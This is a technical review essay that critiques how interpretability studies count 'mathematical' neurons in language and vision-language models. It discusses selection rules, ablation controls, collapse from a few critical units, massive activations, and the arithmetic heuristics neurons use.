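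Cui and colleagues adapted their selection rule from work on human languages, where shares are usually calculated over the whole model. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) reports that the neurons critical for processing a language are often less than 1% of the total, with roughly 0.3% shared between languages and another 0.3% exclusive to one. The two Qwen 7B lists together come to 0.5%. A similar rule thus selects a similarly small share of neurons for French or Chinese as for geometry. The thresholds may differ, so the match could be a coincidence, but it is a reason not to conclude much from a small share alone.

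### Counting neurons by the words they promote

The 0.03% comes from Rai and Yao (2024), in *An Investigation of Neuron Activation as a Unified Lens to Explain Chain-of-Thought*. They studied Llama2-7B, a text model that Meta released in 2023, while it wrote out step-by-step solutions to GSM8K problems. Their procedure has three stages:

1. They ran 20 problems and, at each generated token, kept the 20 most active feed-forward neurons in every layer.
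2. They multiplied each candidate's output vector by the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits, which gives the tokens the neuron promotes most. A candidate stayed in if its top 20 included at least two words from a hand-written list for one of seven concepts. The list for addition was "add", "addition", "+", "sum" and "plus".
3. They showed the 20 tokens to GPT-4 and asked whether the neuron promotes the concept, yes or no.

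They report 113 neurons for Llama2-7B, though their counts by concept add up to 112. The same procedure found 112 in Llama3-8B.

| Concept | Llama2-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Logical connectors ("then", "therefore") | 65 | 54 |
| Addition | 18 | 20 |
| Subtraction | 2 | 6 |
| Multiplication | 5 | 6 |
| Division | 2 | 8 |
| Equality | 6 | 8 |
| Calculation in general ("formula", "equation") | 14 | 10 |

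Llama2-7B has 352,256 feed-forward neurons (32 layers of 11,008), so 113 neurons are 0.03% of the total. More than half of those 113 promote connecting words that are just as common in legal arguments or recipes. The four arithmetic operations account for only 27 neurons, less than 0.01% of the total.

Even within this one study, the percentage depends on the denominator. Rai and Yao asked GPT-4 roughly 1,300 questions, each about one neuron and one concept. The 113 neurons are 0.03% of the neurons in the model, but their number is about 9% of the number of questions.

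The count also depends on the number of sample problems, but in the opposite direction from the overlap study. Rai and Yao treat a neuron as a candidate if it is among the most active at even one step of one solution, so adding problems can lengthen their list but never shorten it.

The figure of 113 undercounts the neurons that do arithmetic, for two reasons. First, none of the seven word lists contains a numeral, so the Llama neuron that raises the logits of numbers from 150 to 180 would fail at the second stage, although it contributes to the answer more directly than a neuron for the word "plus" does. Second, the method, unlike amplification, assumes that the model's intermediate states use the same vector space as its output vocabulary. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, names this assumption as the main limitation of reading vectors as words. The assumption is least safe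 in early layers, because every later layer can still transform what they add.

Rai and Yao tested their 113 neurons against a random control, which the 96.3% figure lacks. Adding random noise to the output vectors of the 113 neurons lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 16.8% to 4.5%. Adding it to the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered accuracy only to 11.4%, so the 113 matter more than random ones.

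That comparison probably flatters them, though. With noise, the layer computes

$$\sum_i a_i(x)\,(v_i + \text{noise})$$

so each corrupted neuron injects noise in proportion to its activation $a_i$. The chosen neurons were selected for being active. On the standard prompt their average activation was 2.51, against 1.15 for random neurons, so each of them would add about 2.2 times as much noise, whatever its output vector promotes. The ratio of the two accuracy losses is also about 2.2. This may be a coincidence, as accuracy need not fall in proportion to noise, but the control would be much more convincing with random neurons of matching activity. In Llama3-8B the test broke down altogether: noise in just 10 to 20 random neurons took accuracy from 45% to below 2%.

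### Shares that the experimenter sets

In other studies, researchers choose the share in advance, as Han and colleagues did when they set it at 0.1% for each task. *RACE* (2026), which presents a method for scoring neurons, takes the 50 neurons in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B that score highest on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and removes those that also score highly on ordinary Wikipedia text. Across the model's 32 layers, that leaves at most 1,600 feed-forward neurons, or 0.35% of its 458,752.

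Fixing the share of neurons in advance allows a fair comparison between methods of choosing them. Suppressing the feed-forward neurons that RACE selected cut accuracy on MATH-500 from 50.4% to 8.8%, while accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell by only three points. Another scoring method with the same limit of 50 neurons per layer left MATH-500 accuracy at 51%. Suppressing sets of about the same size can therefore have very different effects, so the percentage alone is not very informative.

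Sometimes researchers set a cut-off on a score and count the neurons that meet it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports 28 addition neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. The score is the proportion of a neuron's output vector that lies in a subspace linked to the answer, and the researchers chose the threshold of 0.4 by eye. The 28 neurons are 0.2% of the neurons in that layer and 0.006% of those in the model, but the second figure would be the model's full share of addition neurons only if no other layer contained them.

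The effect of a cut-off on these shares is clearest when one study reports results with and without one. In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) sorted the feed-forward neurons of LLaVA 1.5 7B by whether they respond to images, text or both. When they required a probability of at least 80%, they classed 5.4% as visual, 14.2% as textual and 5.5% as multimodal, leaving about three-quarters unlabelled. When they instead gave each neuron its most likely type, every neuron received a label.

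### What makes two shares comparable

Comparing shares without these details leads to odd conclusions. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports 5,228 grammar neurons in a model with the dimensions of Llama3-8B, or 1.1% of its feed-forward neurons. That is about 47 times the 112 arithmetic reasoning neurons that Rai and Yao found in Llama3-8B. The gap is mostly due to a difference in method, since only one of the two procedures required neurons to promote words from a short list.

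A share is usable only if the paper reporting it states the kind of unit, the pool it is a share of, the inputs and the score, and the exact cut-off, with results for a few alternative cut-offs. *H-Neurons* (2025), a study of neurons associated with false statements, is a good example of how to report the denominator and the baseline. It reports these neurons as a share of all neurons in the model, usually less than one in a thousand, and compares classifiers built on them with classifiers built on random neurons.

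Comparison with random neurons is the minimum test, and it may be too easy to pass. *Pre-carved Niches* (Li and Li, 2026) selected the top 1% of neurons for each of 14 tasks in a small model and followed the selections through early training. Before any training, when the weights were still random, the selections for two closely related grammar tasks already overlapped by 15%, which is 15 times what random selection would give. This was only 3.6 times the overlap between other related pairs of grammar tasks, which the paper uses as a baseline. For a claim about mathematics, the corresponding baseline would come from applying the same selection and labelling to ordinary text.

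## What happens when the shared neurons are switched off

Amplifying a unit can show which words it promotes, but not whether the model's performance depends on it. To test this, Cui and colleagues set the weights of all the shared units to zero in three vision-language models and ran each model on six benchmarks. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen units from the same layers and weight matrices.

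| Model | Units switched off | MathVista | ScienceQA | MME | POPE | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 48.8 | 54.5 | 1681 | 86.2 | 0.503 |
| | Shared | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.000 |
| | Random | 36.4 | 45.6 | 1510 | 75.9 | 0.482 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | None | 52.6 | 52.5 | 1535 | 87.2 | 0.461 |
| | Shared | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.000 |
| | Random | 32.6 | 34.1 | 1242 | 74.5 | 0.393 |
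| InternVL2.5-4B | None | 60.4 | 97.4 | 1670 | 90.8 | 0.491 |
| | Shared | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.000 |
| | Random | 34.4 | 63.4 | 1353 | 82.2 | 0.272 |

The MathVista scores are for answers with written-out reasoning. ScienceQA has science questions, and MMMU has college-level exam questions. MME tests perception and some simple reasoning, and POPE tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture. Scores on the sixth benchmark, a harder version of MMMU, follow the same pattern, except that InternVL2.5-4B scored zero even before the shared neurons were switched off.

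Cui and colleagues conclude that the shared units are both "necessary" and "specific" for multi-step inference. The table supports "necessary", at least for the set as a whole, but contradicts "specific". A typical POPE question, such as whether there is a chair in the image, takes no multi-step inference, yet the models fail on POPE as completely as on MathVista.

### What a score of zero means

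A zero on MME is hard to get. Each image comes with two questions, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". The score for a subtask is the percentage of questions answered correctly plus the percentage of images with both questions answered correctly. According to *MME* (2023), random guessing gives 50% on the first measure and 25% on the second, or about 75 points out of 200. A model that always answered "yes" would still get 50. A total of zero therefore suggests that the model no longer gives usable answers.

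The zero on POPE is more ambiguous because Cui and colleagues publish a single number without saying which metric it is. Their appendix mentions accuracy, precision, recall, F1 and the share of yes answers. The main metric in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), which introduced POPE, is F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

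Precision is the share of the model's yes answers that are right, and recall is the share of the objects present that it confirms. The correct answer to half of the questions is yes, so a model that always said "no" would have an accuracy of 50% but an F1 of zero. A model that still answers in good English could therefore score zero if the column shows F1, but not if it shows accuracy.

A model's score also depends on how the evaluation extracts its answer. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) distinguishes several methods, one of which searches the generated text for "yes" or "no". A rule that counted any text without a "no" as a yes would give gibberish an F1 of 67%.

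The MMMU result is odd for a similar reason. The scoring procedure in *MMMU* (2023) picks a random option if it finds no valid answer to a multiple-choice question, so even gibberish should score above zero. Cui and colleagues must have used a stricter rule or had no output to score. Together, the zeros look like those of a model that can't write usable text, and such a model would fail at mathematics even if its reasoning were intact.

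### A handful of units can destroy a model's language

The same all-zero pattern appears in research that is not specifically about mathematics. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for the smallest set of units whose loss destroys a language model. They added random noise to an input 100 times and ranked units by how much their activations changed. Then they switched units off in that order until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. At a perplexity of 10, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

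Switching off between 3 and 45 units was enough in the 21 models Qin and colleagues tried. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a close relative of the backbone of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, needed 10, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 9.75 to about 96,000. In three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters, scores fell to zero on all seven benchmarks, which covered coding, factual questions and following instructions as well as mathematics. Qin and colleagues take this as evidence that the units control core language processing rather than particular tasks. That interpretation also fits the zeros in Cui and colleagues' table.

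The collapse is sudden. Llama 3.2 3B has four critical units and a normal perplexity of 13.5. Switching off any three of them leaves perplexity at 30 or below, but switching off all four raises it to about 387,000. If a model scores zero after thousands of units are switched off, we can therefore infer little about how many of them mattered.

Qin and colleagues also found that a model's critical units are the same across different kinds of text and different languages, and stay the same through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These units are few and related models share them, yet a 30-token Wikipedia passage about some reviews is enough to find them.

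In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) ran similar experiments on two vision-language models. They ranked units while the models described photographs of ten kinds of object, then switched off the top-ranked units step by step. They counted a model as collapsed when perplexity jumped at least tenfold in one step and its descriptions matched the images no better than chance.

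Switching off five feed-forward neurons made LLaVA-1.5-7B collapse, after which it produced repeated characters or nothing at all. The five neurons were the same for all ten kinds of object. Three were in layer 1 and two in layer 30, counting the 32 layers from zero. Switching off four coordinates of the feed-forward output vector, two in each of those layers, was also enough. The other model, InstructBLIP, collapsed after the loss of between 1,000 and 14,400 units, depending on the object and on where in the feed-forward part the units were.

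Damage to the image encoder had a different effect. With 17% to 30% of the encoder's units switched off, LLaVA still wrote fluently, and its perplexity rose at most about fourfold, but its descriptions no longer matched the pictures. Cui and colleagues' table contains no such contrast between abilities.

### Why so few units matter so much

The most likely explanation involves a few very large values in the residual stream. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that certain coordinates take very large, nearly constant values at the first token and, in some models, at punctuation marks or words like "and". In Llama 2 7B, the largest value is about 2,600, while the median is 0.2. Setting four of these values to zero cut average accuracy on five question-answering tests from 69% to 37%, which is close to guessing. Setting them to their averages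 over other texts left accuracy at 69%. This suggests that the model needs these values to work, even though they carry almost no information about the particular input.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how the values arise. In one or two early feed-forward blocks, some neurons have nearly parallel input weights for the two terms whose product is their activation, so their contribution to an affected coordinate $k$ grows with the square of the match between the input $x$ and a single direction $s$:

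$$\text{output}_k \approx \lambda\,(s \cdot x)^2$$

The factor $\lambda$ is very large, and an input that matches $s$ twice as well produces an output four times as large. This output stays in the residual stream until a late block cancels it by adding a similar value with the opposite sign.

Between those two blocks, each layer rescales its input vector to a standard length before using it. Suppose a vector has 4,096 coordinates of about 0.2, so its length is about 13. Two coordinates of 2,600 and 1,500 raise the length to about 3,000, so rescaling makes the ordinary coordinates more than 200 times smaller than without them. The layer then receives nearly the same vector at that position whatever the text is about. Many attention heads direct much of their attention to this nearly constant vector, which limits how much they bring in from other positions. Zeroing the huge values therefore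 disturbs all these heads at once.

In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward part of layer 1 creates the huge values, and the feed-forward part of layer 30 cancels them. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro found the critical units of LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose backbone descends from Llama 2, in the same two layers. They ranked LLaVA's units by activation size alone, which would put units that create or cancel the huge values at the top.

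For InstructBLIP, units were ranked by activation size multiplied by gradient, which could explain some of the difference between the two models. A small change to a huge constant activation barely alters the rescaled vector, so its gradient is small. The method may therefore have ranked InstructBLIP's most vital units low.

However, the damage varies between models. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) found in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* that zeroing the huge values raised perplexity from 7.3 to about 18,400 in Llama 3.2 3B, but only from 4.9 to 5.3 in Falcon 2 11B. Replacing the values with their averages was harmless in nearly every model they tested.

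### Vital units in the shared set

Cui and colleagues' detection rule would tend to select units like these, because a neuron that writes a huge value at the first token has a large effect on every input, and related models inherit it. Few of the shared units are feed-forward neurons, but a few may be enough. Some of the shared key units could be vital for a related reason, since attention heads find the constant vector through its key. This is an inference, but switching off only the shared feed-forward units and then only the shared key units would be an easy way to check it.

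The random control can't rule this explanation out. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the 4,703 shared units amount to as much as a third of all key units, so a random draw from the same matrices would have a chance of up to about one in three of including any given key unit. If the model collapses only when it loses four particular key units together, a random draw would remove all four at most about once in 81 attempts. For four feed-forward neurons, the chance would be far smaller. Random ablation would therefore almost always leave the model working, even if the other 4,699 shared units did nothing important.

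### A test that could show specificity

When a model collapses completely, all its abilities fall to zero, so we can't tell from the experiment whether mathematics suffered more than the rest. A better test would switch off 1% of the shared units, then 5%, then 10%, and record the scores at each step. Models can be impaired without collapsing. On pictures of cars, LLaVA's descriptions got steadily worse as the first four neurons were switched off, while its perplexity stayed almost flat until the fifth.

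Replacing activations with their averages instead of zero would also help, because doing this to a unit that only supplies a constant would do no damage. Owen and colleagues computed separate averages for the first token and for later ones, which is sensible because the values differ so much between the two.

Switching off neurons can have a selective effect in one of the models that collapsed. In *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that help with questions about particular cultures, such as when people in India eat a certain sweet. Their best method scored a neuron by how much more often it was active for one culture than for the culture with the next-highest rate, so a neuron that was always active scored zero. They used half of the questions to select neurons and the other half to test the effect on questions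 about the matching culture and about other cultures.

Switching off 1% of the feed-forward neurons mainly harmed answers about the matching culture. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, that is about 5,300 neurons, more than the 4,703 units that reduced the same model's score to zero when switched off. The two sets contain different kinds of unit, but the number of units switched off is unlikely to explain the collapse.

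The same design would work for mathematics. Researchers could select one set of units using sums, another using word problems and a third using recipes, then test how switching off each set affects arithmetic, geometry, reading and object recognition. They would have to allow for general damage affecting some tests more than others. Cui and colleagues' random ablation removed 25% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's MathVista score but only 12% of its POPE score. If the POPE figure is accuracy, a model could score 50% by guessing, and the loss is 28% of the model's margin over guessing. MathVista scores need the same correction because many of the questions are multiple choice.

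Let $\ell$ be the loss as a percentage of the margin over guessing. A simple measure of specificity is then

$$S = (\ell_{\text{math}} - \ell_{\text{other}})_{\text{chosen}} - (\ell_{\text{math}} - \ell_{\text{other}})_{\text{random}}$$

If switching off the chosen units lowers mathematics scores by 60% and other scores by 15%, while switching off random units lowers them by 20% and 10%, then $S$ is (60 − 15) − (20 − 10), or 35 points. If switching off the chosen units reduces every score to zero, the first bracket is 100 − 100 = 0, whatever the units normally do.

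The random units should match the chosen ones in layer, type and activation size on ordinary text. Cui and colleagues matched layer and type but not activation size. Weight size can't substitute for activation size, because *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that zeroing the largest weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B did no harm. Yet in Qin and colleagues' experiments, switching off 11 units in the instruction-tuned version of that model raised its perplexity from 12 to about 400.

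Units with activations thousands of times larger than the rest would need a separate test, because no other unit is similar enough to serve as a control. If switching off the remaining shared units harmed arithmetic more than reading, and switching off matched random units did not, there would be a good case for calling the shared units mathematical. Christ et al. and Han et al. have reported that switching off the units they selected largely spares other abilities, though they chose those units in quite different ways.

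## Neurons for addition and other arithmetic in text models

Studies of plain sums are less affected by the total collapse that spoils Cui and colleagues' ablation test. The model only has to produce one token, and researchers can easily test thousands of sums that differ only in their numbers. These studies are the best evidence that a small set of neurons can do a recognisable piece of mathematics.

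### How a "bag of heuristics" adds two numbers

Nikankin and colleagues traced short prompts such as "226 − 68 =" through Llama 3 8B. The first feed-forward layer adds information about each number at that number's position. One neuron in this layer responds to numbers near 17 or 170, another to numbers above 100, and a third to numbers that end in 8. A few attention heads then copy this information to the last position. Six heads are enough for addition, subtraction or division, while multiplication takes 20. From layer 16 onward, feed-forward neurons at the last position turn the two numbers and the operator into an answer.

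Each of these late neurons follows a simple rule, which Nikankin and colleagues call a heuristic. They sorted the rules into five types:

- Range: a number or the result lies in an interval, such as 150 to 180.
- Remainder: a number or the result leaves a certain remainder, such as 2 after division by 5.
- Digit pattern: a number or the result has certain digits, such as a 5 in the tens place.
- Identical numbers: the two numbers are equal.
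- Several results: in division, the result is one of a few unrelated values, such as 1, 2, 7 or 8.

For 87 + 167 = 254, neuron 9208 in layer 31, the last layer, should be active because its labels are "result from 240 to 270" and "tens digit 5". The ten numbers its output vector promotes most are 250 to 259. Neuron 2919 in the same layer should be inactive because it responds to results with a 6 in the tens place. Neuron 1463 in layer 17 responds to numbers that leave a remainder of 2 after division by 5, as both 87 and 167 do. It doesn't promote 254, and its output probably serves as input for later layers.

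The model must also get the last digit right, for example to answer 254 rather than another number in the 250s. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that help with the last digit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a closely related model, using all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. For each possible last digit, they found at least one neuron whose effect on the answer almost perfectly separates sums ending in that digit from the rest. They also found a neuron that distinguishes odd sums from even ones.

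With made-up strengths, three such neurons would choose between candidates like this:

| Candidate | Result is 250 to 259 | Last digit is 4 | Result is even | Total added to logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 254 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 244 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 264 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 255 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The correct answer gets the highest score even though no neuron in the table is specific to 254. In the real model, many more neurons contribute, and most of them follow less regular patterns.

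### How many neurons a sum needs

Nikankin and colleagues needed about 200 neurons per layer for each operation, or about 3,200 across layers 16 to 31, which is 0.7% of the model's neurons. Faithfulness was high when they kept these neurons and replaced the activations of the others in those layers with their averages.

Faithfulness here can be high even when the model gets a sum wrong. It is calculated from a score, which is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token. If the correct answer has a logit of 18 and a wrong answer has 20, the score is 0.9 although the model answers wrongly. If the score with everything ablated is 0.2, faithfulness is (0.9 − 0.2)/(1.0 − 0.2), or about 88%.

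The ablation tests are more direct because they measure accuracy. Switching off all the neurons for a given heuristic, such as "the first number is even", lowered accuracy on sums that fit the heuristic from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy fell less on sums that didn't fit it. The model kept most of its accuracy because several other heuristics support each answer.

In another test, the researchers took a single sum, worked out which heuristics should apply to it, and switched off the neurons labeled with those heuristics. This did far more damage than switching off the same number of neurons whose heuristics did not apply. This is a demanding control because the comparison neurons also do arithmetic. In Pythia-6.9B, a text model from another developer, removing 25 well-chosen neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

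The labels are looser than these results suggest. If 1,000 sums fit a rule, a neuron gets that rule's label when at least 600 of the 1,000 sums it responds to most strongly also fit the rule. Nikankin and colleagues could label 91% of the top neurons this way. But half of all sums fit a rule like "the first number is even", so a neuron with no preference would score about 50% on that rule, not far below the 60% needed for a label. It would help to know how many low-ranked neurons also get a label.

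The heuristics also explain some of the model's mistakes. In a comparison of 50 correct and 50 incorrect sums, the incorrect ones had slightly more neurons whose heuristics applied, but those neurons gave less total support to the right answer. This pattern fits a model that combines many weighted rules of thumb better than one that carries out the addition method taught in school.

Addition and multiplication seem to use many of the same neurons, perhaps because a neuron that promotes the numbers from 250 to 259 is useful however the model arrived at 254. Nikankin and colleagues report that the sets for two operations, with 3,200 neurons each, have an average Jaccard overlap of 54%. They consider this overlap low and treat each operation as having its own circuit. But it means that two sets have about 2,240 neurons in common, or 70% of each set, whereas random sets of that size would overlap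 by less than 1%.

The study found the same general mechanism in Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, although the last two get most additions wrong. So separately trained models can develop the same kind of solution. The researchers didn't look for matching neurons across the models, so this doesn't show that they have them.

### The same calculation in symbols, code and words

A model may solve a problem in one form and fail in another. In tests by Naganna and colleagues, Llama 3 8B got 97% of multiplications right when they were written as Python code, 75% in symbols and 65% as word problems. For Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model they studied, the figures were 73%, 21% and 48%. Different neurons might do the arithmetic in each format, or the same neurons might receive worse information in the formats where the model does poorly.

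To find out, Naganna and colleagues wrote the same calculations in all three formats, so that the next token was always the answer. They ranked the neurons separately for each format and operation, using attribution patching and then activation patching on 100 problems that the model had solved. Finally, they kept only the neurons that ranked in the top $k$ of their layer in all three formats.

This ranking compares one sum with another, so it tends to leave out neurons that respond similarly to every sum. That makes it better suited to finding arithmetic neurons than Cui and colleagues' rule.

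The overlap between the three formats was highest for lists of 50 to 100 neurons per layer and fell for longer lists. Naganna and colleagues argue that a large pool of generic neurons would instead make the overlap rise steadily with list length. The pattern suggests that the overlap is greatest among the most important neurons, but a few generic neurons could still be at the top of every list.

The causal tests are more informative. In the keep-only test, the researchers took all feed-forward neurons from layer 16 onward that were outside the shared set and replaced them with their averages. Faithfulness came close to its maximum for addition and subtraction with $k$ between 100 and 500, but recovered more gradually for multiplication and division. In the knockout test, replacing only the shared neurons with their averages quickly lowered faithfulness, while replacing the same number of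 random neurons had little effect. Both tests use the same logit ratio as Nikankin and colleagues, so they don't measure accuracy either.

### Repairing a failed sum with activations from another format

Naganna and colleagues took calculations that a model solved in one format but not in another. They copied only the shared neurons' activations at the last position from the successful run into the failed one.

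| Operation | Failures in symbols repaired by the activations from code or words |
|---|---|
| Addition | more than 97% |
| Subtraction | more than 97% |
| Multiplication | 80% to 85% |
| Division | about 90% from words; less consistent from code |

The addition and subtraction figures are for $k$ of about 50. Copying the activations of the same number of random neurons repaired almost nothing. For division, the repair from code got worse with larger sets, possibly because they included neurons that behave differently in code.

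At 50 neurons per layer, the 16 layers contain at most 800 shared neurons, or 0.17% of the model's neurons. The actual number is lower, because a neuron counts as shared only if it is on all three lists. The keep-only test needed longer lists, with upper limits of 1,600 to 8,000 neurons, or 0.35% to 1.7%. It takes fewer neurons to transfer an answer into an otherwise intact model than to produce the answer when the other late neurons are fixed at their average values.

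Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activations of one shared circuit, not from separate circuits. Their experiment supports this for the last part of the calculation but gives weaker evidence about the earlier part, because the copied activations come from a run that has already computed the answer. Suppose the model solves 17 × 23 in code but not in symbols. In the code run, neurons that promote numbers in the 390s and numbers ending in 1 are active. Copying their activations into the symbolic run more or less supplies the answer, 391. This is a substantial finding, because it shows that the neurons mean the same thing in both formats. But the original failure could still have come from an attention head that brought in the wrong number.

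Some evidence suggests that the earlier parts of the model differ between types of problem. Naganna and colleagues cite work that found a sparse set of attention connections that carries the numbers to the last position in plain sums but fails for word problems and code. Their own tests leave all attention heads and the first 16 layers intact, so the shared set is in the later layers, which act after the model has read the problem.

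The shared neurons also don't all keep exactly the same role in every format. On average, 30.6% of those in Llama 3 8B had identical heuristic labels for symbols, code and words. The figure was 53.9% for addition and between 20% and 25% for the other operations. This standard is strict, because a neuron can have several labels and a single difference counts as a mismatch. Randomly shuffled labels matched only 1% to 5% of the time. A more lenient measure, the average overlap between a neuron's labels in two formats, was 0.76 for multiplication. That overstates how consistent the labels are, because a few kinds of label are so common that shuffled labels gave 0.57.

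The study tested three models, all from the Llama 3 family, on problems with two whole numbers and an answer below 1,000. A larger answer would take several tokens, and a school word problem may take several steps. The result covers three ways of writing a sum, but not arithmetic read from images.

### Twenty-eight neurons that also add months and hours

*Arithmetic in the Wild* examines a much smaller set, the 28 addition neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. To find the month six months after August, the model treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14, and only later turns 14 into February. This was the puzzle that the paper started from, because language models represent the months at points around a circle, and one might expect the model to move halfway around it instead.

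The researchers established this by moving the intermediate result from one problem to another. When they moved the result of "6 + 8 =" into an unrelated question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they put the result of the August question into an addition prompt, the model answered 14 or, surprisingly, 114. The experiment even worked with many questions the model had got wrong. In 63% of those tests, the model had computed the right sum but failed to convert it to the right month.

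The 28 neurons that do the adding fall into six groups, and the activations in each group repeat with a fixed period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. A group with period $T$ in effect places the sum $n$ on a circle at the angle

$$\theta_T = \frac{360^\circ \times n}{T}$$

with whole turns removed. No single neuron has to know the angle. Each one contributes an arrow with a fixed direction and a length that depends on its activation, and the arrows add up to one that points roughly to the right place.

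For "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22:

| Period | Angle for 22 | Sums up to 100 with the same angle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | all even numbers |
| 5 | 144° | 2, 7, 12, 17, 22 and so on |
| 10 | 72° | 2, 12, 22, 32 and so on |
| 20 | 36° | 2, 22, 42, 62, 82 |
| 50 | 158° | 22, 72 |
| 100 | 79° | 22 |

The circle with period 100 alone could identify the answer, but 22 and 23 are less than 4° apart on it. They are on opposite sides of the circle with period 2. When the researchers switched off only the two neurons with period 2, probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours. The circles also explain the unexpected answer 114. Since 100 is a multiple of all six periods, 14 and 114 have the same angle on every circle.

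These groups resemble the remainder heuristics in Nikankin and colleagues' study, but they are more organised than the word "bag" suggests. The two accounts are compatible, because layer 18 could compute the sum in this form and the range and digit neurons in later layers could help turn it into a number token.

The researchers then switched off either the 28 neurons or the other 14,308 neurons in layer 18. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with calendar questions limited to one cycle (up to 7 days, 12 months or 24 hours ahead).

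| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 active in layer 18 | The 28 switched off | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6 | 86.4 | 24.1 | 0.5 |
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 89.8 | 40.8 | 14.3 |
| Months | 81.3 | 77.8 | 36.8 | 8.3 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 80.6 | 50.7 | 4.2 |

Switching off the 28 neurons lowers addition accuracy by 70 points, while switching off the other 14,308 lowers it by only eight. There is no test with 28 random neurons, but switching them off could hardly have a large effect when switching off nearly the whole layer has such a small one. Most of the errors behind the eight-point drop involved two large numbers, so the selection threshold of 0.4 probably excluded some neurons with long periods.

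The other 31 layers were working normally, including those that prepare the numbers and those that turn the sum into a token, so this result does not show that the model needs only 28 neurons for addition. Nikankin and colleagues set a much stricter test, because their 3,200 neurons had to do the work of half the model's feed-forward layers.

Scoring neurons one at a time can also distort these counts if some neurons can compensate for others. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that favour words beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of them has almost no effect while the other five remain, but removing all six changes the prediction drastically. If arithmetic neurons are similarly redundant, patching them one by one will underestimate the importance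 of some of them.

### Whether "mathematical" is the right word

Neurons for months, weekdays and hours are almost entirely a subset of the addition neurons. Of the 28 addition neurons, 15 also met the threshold for weekdays, 16 for months and 25 for hours. Switching off all 28 removed about three-quarters of the model's margin over chance in addition, and between half and two-thirds in the calendar tasks. The set would look rather unspecific if a test counted calendar questions as general knowledge, and more specific if it counted them as arithmetic. "Addition neurons" is a safer description than "mathematical neurons", because it describes what they do without implying that they are used only for mathematics.

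Shilov and colleagues searched for groups of neurons without choosing a task beforehand. They ran ten million prompts, mostly from web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts, through Llama-3.1-8B and looked for neurons that repeatedly influenced the same predictions together. They found thousands of groups, including one of eight neurons in layers 18 and 19 that does addition. In one example, a sentence reports 43 active cases, "40 at the border and" some number elsewhere. The model continues with "three", but without the eight neurons it ranks "four" higher. Another group, with 42 neurons in layers 18 to 21, is used for multiplication, division and converting kilometres to miles.

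Their method of scoring neurons also provides a check on the 28. In layer 18, it ranked 17 of them among its top 40 for plain addition, where a random choice of 40 would include fewer than one on average. For weekdays, it recovered 14 of the 15. Two quite different procedures therefore identified many of the same neurons, although both studies used the same model.

Arora and colleagues used an automatic system to describe their last-digit neurons from the text that activates them. Few of the descriptions mention addition. The system linked the best neuron for sums ending in 1 to the word "and" before lists, and one of the best for sums ending in 7 to years ending in 7 in texts about US presidents. Automatic descriptions are often unreliable, but these are plausible. A neuron that promotes numbers ending in 7 could help complete a date, and ordinary text contains many more dates than sums.

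Small sets of neurons are also common outside mathematics. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B account almost completely for its choice between singular and plural verbs in simple test sentences. In Shilov and colleagues' study, common phrases are the largest class of groups, at 42%, while retrieval and computation together make up less than 4%. The small size of the arithmetic sets is therefore weak evidence for a special mathematical module.

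Both groups also found neurons that were important for almost everything. Arora and colleagues removed 12 of them from their circuits by hand because they appeared in every task. Shilov and colleagues set aside 17 that ranked among the most influential in their layer on more than 20% of prompts. Three of the four they name in their example about "an" are also on Arora and colleagues' list. The two lists come from a base model and its instruction-tuned relative, so these neurons, like Qin and colleagues' critical units, are shared between related models but are not specific to mathematics.

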